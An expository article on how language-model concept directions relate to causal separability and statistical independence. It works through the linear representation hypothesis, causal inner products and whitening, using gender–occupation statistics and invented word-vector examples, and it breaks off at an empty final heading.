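# Causal Separability and Statistical Independence as Criteria for Concept Representations in Language Models

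## Concepts, counterfactual word pairs and the two criteria

A large language model predicts the next word of a text. It represents words and stretches of text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and much research tries to match human concepts such as gender, tense or language to particular directions among these vectors. Doing this for two concepts at once requires a rule for when they should have separate directions. One candidate is causal separability, which means that each concept can vary while the other stays fixed. Another is statistical independence, which means that the value of one concept gives no information about the value of the other.

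Gender and occupation meet the criterion of causal separability but not that of statistical independence. "Male nurse" makes sense and differs from "female nurse" only in gender, but most nurses in English text are women. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) starts from the same two facts, that people of any gender can do any job and that most occupations have a gender imbalance large enough to create a statistical association.

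Online biographies give a sense of its size. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected about 397,000 biographies of people in twenty-eight occupations from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and inferred a binary gender from the pronouns. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) lists the counts for a slightly smaller copy of the collection. Four of the occupations are enough for illustration.

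| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
| Journalist | 9,873 | 10,077 | 49% |

No cell is empty, and the first two rows are badly lopsided.

### How a model scores the next word

Just before it predicts a word, a language model has turned the preceding text x into a single vector, the context embedding λ(x). It also holds one vector for every word y of its output vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y). The dot product of the two is the word's score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

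P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′)), where the sum runs over all words y′ in the vocabulary.

In the smallest version of LLaMA-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, the vocabulary has 32,000 entries and each vector has 4,096 numbers. (Strictly, the entries are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments.)

For a comparison of two words the denominator cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

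If "king" scores 2 points higher than "queen" in some context, it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. Other words in the vocabulary don't affect this ratio, which depends only on the context embedding and the difference between the two words' fixed vectors. Studying concepts in this setting therefore largely means studying such differences.

### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. They formalize it as a hidden variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. For example, a sentence about a bearded monarch makes the value "male" more likely, and "male" favors "king" over "queen". They adapt this formalization from work on image generators by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023),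 in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*.

For simplicity, W has two values, 0 and 1, in a fixed order, so male⇒female means that 0 is male and 1 is female. Each concept defines counterfactual pairs of outputs, (Y(0), Y(1)), that differ only in the value of W. "Man" and "woman" form such a pair, and so do "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues also assume that the output word determines the value of W, so "king" means that W = 0.

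The vocabulary is convenient for studying concepts because it is finite and each word has one vector, the same in every context, which the model uses directly to compute the word's probability. A researcher can therefore write down a concept as a list of word pairs and compute with it, without first deciding what a typical context looks like.

In practice the lists are short and somewhat noisy. Park and colleagues used 11 pairs for male⇒female and 46 for English⇒French. They could not use "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into two tokens. The French word "est" (east) is also the first fragment of "estuary".

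This convenient set-up has a limited scope. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that theory built on it covers only a model's last layer, whose output is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. The survey adds that many features of interest have no natural counterfactual pair, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in an earlier Claude model. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), truthfulness has no such pair either, and a single pair can differ in several concepts at once. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different chess pieces. Averaging over many pairs helps, unless they all share the same accidental difference.

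### Causal separability

For two binary concepts W and Z, Y(w, z) is the output that has value w for W and value z for Z. Park and colleagues call W and Z causally separable if Y(w, z) is well-defined for all four combinations of w and z.

Their example of causally separable concepts is English⇒French and male⇒female. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender, so either concept can change while the other stays fixed. Their example of concepts that are not causally separable is English⇒French and English⇒Russian. An English word, a French word and a Russian word cover three of the combinations, but the fourth would need a word that has changed from English to both French and Russian, and no such word exists.

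The definition contains no probabilities, so a combination that occurs once in a million sentences counts as much as a common one.

In English, gender and occupation fit the definition only if outputs can be phrases or longer texts. "Nurse" covers both men and women, so there is no pair of words like "king" and "queen", whereas French has "infirmier" and "infirmière". Phrases can express all four combinations of man or woman with nurse or surgeon. De-Arteaga and colleagues built such outputs on a large scale by removing the first names from biographies and swapping words such as "he" and "she", while keeping everything else the same.

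They also warn about a limit of counterfactual pairs in general. An edited biography shows what a classifier would predict if the text had used the other gender's markers, but not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because much else that correlates with gender would also have changed. Causal separability, as defined here, concerns the edited text, not how people come to be nurses.

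Causal separability has other meanings in the literature. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, on which separability depends on how the output is generated. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call two concepts causally separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. This definition concerns causal influence, so two concepts can fail it and still pass the four-places test. Gender and occupation do, for example, if being a woman makes a person more likely to enter nursing. Marinov and colleagues also conclude that languages in multilingual models are "largely separable but not independent", but their evidence for "not independent" is leftover geometric overlap between directions, which is different from probabilistic dependence. From here on, separability means that all four outputs exist.

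### Statistical independence

Two concepts are statistically independent when

P(W = w, Z = z) = P(W = w) · P(Z = z) for every w and z.

By this test, gender and occupation are far from independent among nurses and surgeons. Of the 32,244 people in those two rows, 59% are nurses and 40% are men. If the two concepts were independent, about 7,670 of the nurses would be men, but only 1,735 are. The correlation between being a woman and being a nurse is 0.76 within these two occupations. The corresponding correlation for physicians and journalists, from the same collection of biographies, is 0.01. Gender and occupation can therefore be strongly dependent or very nearly independent depending on which two occupations are chosen, even though their separability is the same in both cases.

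The formula requires choosing a distribution P, and this choice matters at least as much as the choice of jobs. Three distributions are common in work on language models.

One distribution gives every word in the vocabulary equal probability. Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are independent under this distribution, so knowing that a randomly drawn word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Most words, such as "under", refer to neither, so Park and colleagues state the assumption in terms of numerical projections, which exist for every word. In a footnote, they restrict the assumption to the vocabulary and concede that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural language.

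Running text is another, but a text that mentions a carpenter often leaves the carpenter's gender open. Ju and colleagues searched Reddit and Wikipedia for phrases such as "female carpenter". Their method cannot recover the gender where no adjective marks it, so they had to fill in the joint distribution with US labor statistics. On Reddit, writers were more likely to add "male" or "female" the more women worked in an occupation (a correlation of 0.49), but hardly more likely to do so when the occupation was lopsided in either direction (0.13), so the explicit mentions do not simply mark unusual cases. Comparing counts of "male nurse" and "female nurse" would therefore measure when writers choose to specify gender rather than the share of men among nurses.

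The third distribution is the model's own predictions, either in a single context or over many generated texts. These need not match the data. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) cites US labor statistics for 2025 in which 87.3% of registered nurses are women, and in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) GPT-3.5, by now an old model, made the nurse a woman in 36 of 40 stories. That is close agreement. (It counts as dependence because women were the protagonists of only 172 of the 360 stories about all occupations; a 90% share everywhere would have been compatible with independence.)

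The agreement does not generalize. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares three distributions for the same fifteen occupations: the US workforce, the fine-tuning data of the open model OLMo 3, and the stories OLMo 3 wrote when the prompt did not specify gender. In the fine-tuning data, most of the occupations were associated mainly with men. In the stories, women appeared more often than in the workforce for all but the most male-dominated jobs, and some occupations in which most workers are men had mostly female characters. Every stage of training after the first raised the odds of a female character further, to about three times those of the base model by the end. A claim that gender and occupation are correlated therefore needs to specify the distribution, because an occupation's majority gender can differ between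 distributions.

Suppose the next word in a given context must be "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine". Under the softmax, gender and language are then independent exactly when the score of "queen" minus that of "king" equals the score of "reine" minus that of "roi". If the four scores are 4, 2, 1 and −1 respectively, both differences are −2, so the concepts are independent. If "reine" instead scores 1, all four words still exist, but the concepts are no longer independent because a French word is now more likely to be feminine than an English one.

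### How the two criteria are related

Independence implies separability if both values of W and both values of Z have positive probability. When W and Z are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of two positive numbers, so it is positive and an output with that combination must exist. The condition matters because a concept that never varies, such as language in a purely English corpus, is trivially independent of every other concept, and this does not guarantee that all four outputs exist.

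The contrapositive is that two concepts are dependent if each value occurs but some combination of values never does. For example, if some words are French and some are Russian but none is both, then learning that a word is French rules out its being Russian.

The converse is false, as the example of the nurses and surgeons shows. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) make the same point about images in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible, though unlikely. The paper defines factors as having factorized support when every combination of their individual values has positive probability, and notes that independence implies factorized support but not the reverse. Wang and Jordan had already reached the same condition from causal reasoning in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*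 (2021). They argue that however strongly a hidden common cause correlates two variables, every combination of their values remains possible as long as the common cause never rules out any single value.

In language models, the context is an obvious common cause of this kind. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) identifies it as the reason the part of a model's representation that encodes a concept is statistically dependent on the part that encodes the rest. For example, a text about a hospital ward in 1950 changes the probabilities of gender and occupation together, without either concept having to affect the other.

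A combination of concept values can exist without having positive probability, but this cannot happen in the model's own predictions. The exponential function is never zero, so the softmax gives every word in the vocabulary some probability in every context. A finite corpus, however, may lack a combination by chance, and with many concepts it will lack most of them, as Roth and colleagues observe. A missing combination is therefore weak evidence against separability unless there is a reason why it could not exist, as with French and Russian.

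| Concepts | Do all four outputs exist? | Statistical relation |
|---|---|---|
| English⇒French and male⇒female, over a vocabulary list | Yes: "king", "queen", "roi", "reine" | Nearly independent, on the assumption of Park and colleagues |
| Gender and occupation (nurse or surgeon), over online biographies | Yes, including 1,735 male nurses and 1,972 female surgeons | Correlation of 0.76 |
| English⇒French and English⇒Russian | No: no word is both French and Russian | Dependent wherever both languages occur |

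### Entanglement

The middle row is the contested one, and explaining the dispute requires the term "entangled". Suppose a researcher finds a direction for gender and moves the context embedding λ along it. Gender is entangled with a second concept if this move changes the model's odds on the second concept even with gender held fixed. For example, gender and language are entangled if moving λ toward "female" changes the odds of "roi" versus "king" or of "reine" versus "queen".

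Overlooking the clause about holding the first concept fixed makes correlation look like entanglement. Suppose that in some context (the numbers are invented) a model gives "nurse" a probability of 90% for women and 15% for men, with "surgeon" as the only alternative, and that men and women are equally likely. The overall probability of "nurse" is then 52.5%. If a push toward "female" raises the probability of women to 80% but leaves the odds of nurse against surgeon unchanged within each gender, the probability of "nurse" rises to 75%. This is not entanglement, because the probability rose only through the correlation between occupation and gender.

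Separability is the more stable criterion for deciding whether a model represents two concepts separately, since its result does not change with the corpus or the pair of jobs. It also matches what an editor does when changing "he" to "she". Park and colleagues build their geometry on it, using an inner product that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. But almost any two concepts are separable, and the existence of four outputs is a fact about language that leaves open what training does to a particular model. A model that learns by predicting text gains accuracy from the correlation between gender and nursing. It could in principle store that correlation in the concept directions themselves, which would entangle the two concepts even though they are separable, or somewhere else, for instance in where contexts lie along two otherwise unentangled directions. A classifier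 may predict occupation from the gender direction even in the second case, so its success does not show how the model stores the correlation.

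## Proofs: from causal separability to an inner product

Park and colleagues express causal separability geometrically through a short series of definitions and theorems. Most of these require only linear algebra and the existence of the four outputs. Late in the series, they add a statistical assumption that makes the geometry computable.

### A direction among the word vectors

A concept W has an unembedding direction γ̄_W if every one of its counterfactual pairs satisfies

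γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

In Definition 2.1, the factor α can vary from pair to pair, so "queen" minus "king" and "actress" minus "actor" must point in the same direction but may differ in length. The factor must be positive because a negative α would turn male⇒female into female⇒male.

Theorem 2.2, on measurement, follows by substituting this definition into the earlier formula for the log-odds of two words:

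log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = α λᵀγ̄_W.

The log-odds within any counterfactual pair are therefore linear in the context embedding, and the direction γ̄_W is the same for every pair. Since α is always positive, a context that makes "queen" more likely than "king" must also make "actress" more likely than "actor". Real models can satisfy the definition only approximately.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from λ, has the same mathematical form. But if French texts were disproportionately about men, a gender probe trained on those texts could use French as a clue. The unembedding direction comes from word pairs in which the language stays constant, so it cannot pick up this correlation.

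The total difference between "king" and "reine" is the same whether the route goes through "queen" or "roi". If gender and language are separable concepts with exact unembedding directions that are not parallel, the step from "king" to "queen" must therefore be as long as the step from "roi" to "reine", and the two language steps must also be equally long. "Queen" then differs from "king" in score by exactly as much as "reine" differs from "roi", so gender and language are independent among these four words in every context. The earlier example in which "reine" scored 1 cannot arise in a model that satisfies the definition exactly for both concepts. In such a model, a correlation between gender and language must come from differences between contexts or from combining several such sets of four words.

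### A direction among the contexts

The second kind of direction belongs to the context embeddings. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". By Definition 2.3, λ̄_W is the embedding direction of W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W whenever two conditions hold:

- P(W = 1 | λ₁) > P(W = 1 | λ₀);
- P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀) for every concept Z that is causally separable from W.

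The second condition rules out entanglement by definition. It requires the probabilities of Z to stay constant within each value of W, but not overall, so it allows the earlier case in which "nurse" became more likely only because women did.

Lemma 2.4 connects the two kinds of direction:

λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W.

The proof applies the measurement theorem twice. Moving from λ₀ to λ₁ changes the log-odds within a pair for W by α(λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄_W. The first condition requires this change to be positive. With W fixed, the same move changes the log-odds of Z by α(λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄_Z, which must be zero by the second condition. Since α is positive, (λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄_Z = 0.

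A two-dimensional example with invented vectors makes this concrete. Let "king" be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The unembedding direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (1, 1), at an angle of 45°. The embedding direction for gender is (1, −1). Adding it to λ raises the score of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves "roi" level with "king", because 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0. Adding (1, 0) instead would also raise "roi" over "king" by 1, changing the language along with the gender. Two unembedding directions can therefore be far from perpendicular in a model whose concepts can still be changed one at a time. (Theorem 2.5 states the general result for steering.)

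The later steps depend on the lemma's converse. Suppose a model's vectors are d-dimensional, and there are d − 1 concepts causally separable from W whose unembedding directions, together with γ̄_W, form a basis. The d − 1 equations λ̄ᵀγ̄_Z = 0, one for each such concept Z, then restrict λ̄ to a line, and the condition λ̄ᵀγ̄_W > 0 selects one half of it. Any vector that meets both conditions is therefore the embedding direction λ̄_W, up to its length.

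### Why training does not fix an inner product

The 45° in the example looks like a fact about the model, but it is not one. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace

γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The new score of a word is λᵀA⁻¹(Aγ + β) = λᵀγ + λᵀA⁻¹β. The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax, and every prediction stays as it was. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these predictions, so it cannot favor one version over the other.

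The angles do change. The Euclidean inner product of two concept directions goes from γ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z to γ̄_WᵀAᵀAγ̄_Z, and a suitable A can give two non-parallel directions any angle strictly between 0° and 180°. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) sends (1, 0) to itself and (1, 1) to (0, 1). The gender and language directions are now perpendicular, although the model's predictions are unchanged.

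Replacing γ̄ with Aγ̄ and λ̄ with A⁻ᵀλ̄ leaves products between the two spaces unchanged, because (A⁻ᵀλ̄)ᵀ(Aγ̄) = λ̄ᵀγ̄. Parallel differences also stay parallel, so Definition 2.1 holds either for both versions or for neither. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves results of this kind for several linear properties.

Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models have vectors of the same length and always assign the same scores, exactly one invertible matrix relates their vectors. The proof assumes the standard conditions that each model's context embeddings span the whole space and its matrix of word vectors has full rank. If only the probabilities have to agree, the same vector can also be added to all of a model's word vectors. Marconato and colleagues show that when the vectors do not span their space, a weaker relation links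 only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated the effect in small vision networks by applying an invertible map to a hidden layer and undoing it in the next one. In a digit-recognition network, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity of two images' representations changed by 0.13 on average. Each image kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbors (a Jaccard overlap of 0.72).

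A trained model's coordinates do not seem entirely arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched individual axes of one model's hidden states with the most similar axes of another's, then repeated the comparison after random rotations. Across twelve pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in every pair. In a separate series of models, the difference was close to zero before training and grew during training. The authors suggest Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales each weight's update separately, as a possible source.

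This qualifies the looser claim but not the proof. The axes that training produces are evidently not a random choice among equivalent sets. However, rotations preserve all lengths and angles, so the original and rotated axes have the same Euclidean inner product, and the experiment cannot provide evidence for that inner product over another. De Varda and colleagues also studied hidden states inside the network rather than unembedding vectors.

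Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) address angles more directly in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They analyze a simplified model of next-word prediction with binary hidden concepts, and prove that on part of the training problem gradient descent aligns a concept's embedding direction with its unembedding direction. If the alignment is exact and the model has learned the relevant probabilities correctly, concepts that are separated in the graph of statistical dependencies have unembedding directions that are perpendicular in the ordinary Euclidean sense. So the training procedure might favor certain angles even though the objective does not. But they warn that these conditions can fail in real language models, and they use a statistical criterion for unrelated concepts rather than causal separability.

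### Orthogonality as a requirement

Since training leaves the inner product open, Park and colleagues choose one by what it should do. An inner product on differences between word vectors has the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv,

where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. The Euclidean case is M = I, the identity matrix. Definition 3.1 calls the inner product causal if ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts.

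The inner product is chosen to make the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not a finding about the model. Any d linearly independent directions in a d-dimensional space are orthogonal under some inner product, because a change of coordinates can turn them into the axes. This is equally true of the directions for English⇒French and English⇒Russian, which are not separable, and of directions chosen at random.

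The requirement can fail when there are too many concepts. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. If a model had 4,097 concepts with unembedding directions, all separable from one another, no inner product could meet the definition. This is a serious restriction because almost any two concepts are separable, and the theorems assume that a causal inner product exists. Requiring only approximate orthogonality allows many more directions but makes the result less informative, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, as Lee and colleagues point out in their survey.

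What the definition buys is Theorem 3.2, the unification theorem. Given enough separable concepts to form a basis, a causal inner product converts each unembedding direction into the matching embedding direction:

λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W, up to a positive factor.

The proof uses the converse of Lemma 2.4. The product of Mγ̄_W with γ̄_W is ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_W⟩, which is positive, and its product with γ̄_Z is ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩, which is zero by definition. Therefore, Mγ̄_W is the embedding direction.

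In the two-dimensional example, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes gender and language orthogonal. It sends (1, 0) to (1, −1), the embedding direction found earlier.

Pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. The theorem is useful because it lets a researcher who knows M compute a steering direction from word pairs, which are easy to list. If we change coordinates by multiplying γ by M^(1/2) and λ by M^(−1/2), the two directions of each concept coincide and the causal inner product becomes the ordinary one.

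### Where statistics enter

We still need a way to find M. Park and colleagues use the vocabulary, because it would be impractical to list thousands of concepts, estimate all their directions and solve for an inner product that makes the separable ones orthogonal.

Their Assumption 3.3 concerns word projections, the numbers λ̄_Wᵀγ(y) obtained by projecting each word's vector onto a concept's embedding direction. They assume that if W and Z are causally separable and every word in the vocabulary has equal probability, then λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ are statistically independent. Another footnote weakens independence to zero correlation, because the proof uses only covariances. The argument therefore uses a lack of linear correlation between two columns of numbers, with one row for each word in a list, and not the independence of gender and occupation in running text such as biographies or news articles.

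Separability does not guarantee even that. A vocabulary could contain "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" and still have most of its feminine words in French. The vocabulary depends on how the developers split text into tokens, which does not affect whether the four outputs exist.

Theorem 3.4 then follows in three steps. First, take d mutually separable concepts whose unembedding directions form a basis, scale each direction to length 1 under the causal inner product, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality and unit length together mean that GᵀMG = I, and therefore

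M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

Second, the columns of MG are the embedding directions by the unification theorem, so the d projections of a word are the entries of GᵀMγ. Their covariance matrix across the vocabulary is GᵀM Cov(γ) MG. Its off-diagonal entries are zero by Assumption 3.3, so it is a diagonal matrix, denoted D⁻¹.

Third, GᵀM equals G⁻¹, so the covariance matrix is also G⁻¹ Cov(γ) G⁻ᵀ. Setting this equal to D⁻¹ and rearranging gives

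Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, or equivalently Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D.

Each diagonal entry of D is 1 divided by the variance of one concept's word projections. Orthogonality cannot determine these entries, because a symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions. That leaves d numbers undetermined, or 4,096 for the smallest LLaMA-2 model. They correspond to the lengths of the concept directions, since stretching the space along one of these directions keeps them all mutually orthogonal.

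Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing D. They set D = I, so that every concept's projections have variance 1 when its direction has length 1. Then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the inner product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

This amounts to whitening the word vectors and then measuring ordinary angles. The d concepts in G are orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹ whatever the choice of D, because Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G is diagonal for any entries of D. Other angles do depend on D. For example, the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length lies 45° from each, but after stretching the space twofold along one of them, the sum lies 27° from that one and 63° from the other. The apparent similarity of two concepts that are not causally separable, such as English⇒French and English⇒Russian, therefore depends partly on convention.

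In the example, the covariance matrix of the four words has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), which is four times the M found earlier. The formula works here because the assumption holds. The gender projections of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and their language projections are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is zero.

The formula uses only the word vectors, so computing it requires no list of concepts and no judgment about which are separable. Separability defines what the inner product should achieve, but the formula computes the inner product from the covariance of the word vectors. The result meets the separability requirement only as far as Assumption 3.3 is true. If the projections of two separable concepts are correlated across the vocabulary, their directions will not be orthogonal.

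The formula avoids the ambiguity that undermines Euclidean angles. Replacing γ with Aγ + β turns Cov(γ) into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the factors of A cancel in the inner product, so equivalent models yield the same angles. The formula weights all words equally, but weighting each word by its frequency in text would give equally stable angles, based on different correlations. Cain describes whitening as a "gauge choice", meaning a convention that fixes the coordinates, and the choice of weights is part of that convention.

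### The scope of the theorems

Equal weighting also limits what we can learn from the inner product about any particular context. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and a fourth, argues that the distance between two context embeddings should reflect how much their predictions differ. For small steps, this distance depends on the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities in the current context. These weights change from one context to the next, so the paper argues that no single flat geometry can suffice. Equal weights correspond to λ = 0, where the model gives every word the same probability. The paper also warns against reading log-odds as probabilities. A push that leaves the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged can still change both probabilities if those of other words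 change.

The proofs also cover only binary concepts with single-word counterfactual pairs, at the model's last layer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* avoids the word pairs. It defines a concept, without using separability, as any unit vector in an assumed canonical space, such as one with whitened coordinates, and estimates that vector from a model's responses to contrasting prompts.

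Finally, deriving the formula requires as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, and their directions must be linearly independent. For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, that means 4,096 concepts. Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27, some of which are not separable from one another. The theorems do not cover gender and occupation in English, which lack single-word pairs.

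## Calculations: what orthogonality says about correlations between word projections

Given a table of word vectors, the whitening formula, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v, gives an angle between any two directions, whether or not Assumption 3.3 holds. A short calculation shows what that angle measures.

Take two concepts W and Z whose unembedding directions have length 1 under the formula, and compute their embedding directions as Park and colleagues do: λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, and likewise for Z. If every word in the vocabulary has equal probability, the covariance of the two word projections is

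Cov(λ̄_Wᵀγ, λ̄_Zᵀγ) = λ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ) λ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z = ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩.

Replacing Z with W shows that each projection has variance 1, so the covariance is also the correlation. The cosine of two concept directions under the formula therefore equals the correlation of their word projections over the vocabulary, so orthogonal directions have uncorrelated projections. This identity is exact and holds for any two directions, whether or not the concepts are separable.

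Adding λ̄_W to a context embedding changes the score of each word y by its projection, λ̄_Wᵀγ(y), so in LLaMA-2 each direction produces 32,000 score changes. If the gender and language directions are orthogonal, the score changes from adding one are uncorrelated across words with those from adding the other. By the algebra in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, the whitened length of a vector in context space is the standard deviation of the score changes that adding it causes.

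### A check that could not fail

Park and colleagues end their appendix with what they call a sanity check, plotting one concept's word projection against another's for each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. The projections for male⇒female and English⇒French are uncorrelated, while those for two verb concepts that are not separable, "accept"⇒"accepts" and "add"⇒"adding", are correlated.

They computed the embedding directions for these plots with the whitening formula, so the correlation in each plot must equal the cosine already shown for that pair in the heatmap. The plots could reveal a programming error, but they are not additional evidence for Assumption 3.3. The heatmap is evidence, because the algebra does not require directions estimated from word pairs to be orthogonal under the formula.

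*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same problem in other work on embeddings. Whatever the data, vectors whitened with their own sample covariance have zero mean, identity covariance and an average squared length equal to the number of dimensions. A statistic fixed by these identities therefore carries no information about the data. In a harmless example that Cain gives from the digit-recognition network, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and differed from 1 by about 0.000006 on average afterwards, which shows that the code worked.

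A real test of Assumption 3.3 would need embedding directions that are not derived from Cov(γ), so that the correlation between their word projections is not fixed in advance. Pairs of contexts could provide such directions, but suitable pairs are hard to find.

### Four French job nouns

A single French noun can express both gender and occupation. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional vector for each of the four nouns below. The vectors and text frequencies are invented. Gender is coded as −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and occupation as −1 for mechanic and +1 for nurse.

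| Word | Gender | Job | Vector | Share of uses in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mécanicien | −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | 0.4 |
| mécanicienne | +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 0.1 |
| infirmier | −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| infirmière | +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | 0.4 |

Both steps from masculine to feminine are (2, 0), and both steps from mechanic to nurse are (2, 2). The unembedding directions are therefore (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for job, and the Euclidean cosine between them is 0.71.

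If the vocabulary lists each word once, Cov(γ) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Under the formula, the inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0, so the directions are orthogonal. The embedding directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and projecting the four words onto them reproduces the −1s and +1s in the table.

In running text, however, gender and job have a correlation of 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. Guessing "nurse" for every feminine noun and "mechanic" for every masculine one is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The formula doesn't use text frequencies, so the cosine would be zero even if every mechanic in the corpus were a man.

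### What a right angle leaves open

Several statements about two concepts sound alike but depend on different matrices. In the table, Cov_p(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors, with each word weighted by its frequency in text, and Cov(λ) is the covariance of the context embeddings over some collection of contexts.

| Statement | Quantity that must be zero |
|---|---|
| The word projections are uncorrelated over the word list | γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z |
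| The word projections are uncorrelated over running text | γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov_p(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z |
| The two concepts' scores are uncorrelated across contexts | γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(λ) γ̄_Z |

Only the first follows from orthogonality under the formula. The second would also follow if Cov_p(γ) were a multiple of Cov(γ), but word frequencies are too uneven to make that likely. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) notes that "the" makes up about 5.9% of a large English corpus and "isotropy" about 0.0000035%, so "the" is more than a million times as frequent. A uniform draw from a vocabulary mostly yields rare words (the paper's examples include "scintillation" and "rubato"), whereas a draw from text often yields common words such as "the" and "of".

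The third statement concerns contexts, and here the French example can be taken further. Suppose the model only meets two kinds of context, equally often: hospital scenes, with context embedding (1.03, 0), and garage scenes, with (−1.03, 0). The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Context | mécanicien | mécanicienne | infirmier | infirmière |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1% | 10% | 10% | 79% |
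| Garage | 79% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The average reproduces the text frequencies exactly. Within each kind of scene, gender and job are independent. In a hospital, for example, 89% of the women and 89% of the men are nurses. All of the correlation comes from the positions of the two contexts. Across contexts, the gender score λᵀγ̄_W and the job score λᵀγ̄_Z are perfectly correlated, since both are 1.03 in a hospital and −1.03 in a garage. A classifier that uses only the gender score can therefore tell the two scenes apart every time.

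Steering still works perfectly in this model, because adding a multiple of (1, −1) to either context changes the odds of feminine against masculine without changing the odds of nurse against mechanic. So a model can reproduce a strong correlation between two concepts, and one concept's score can predict the other concept, without any entanglement. Predictive power alone doesn't establish entanglement, though this example doesn't show that trained models work this way.

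### Uncorrelated and independent

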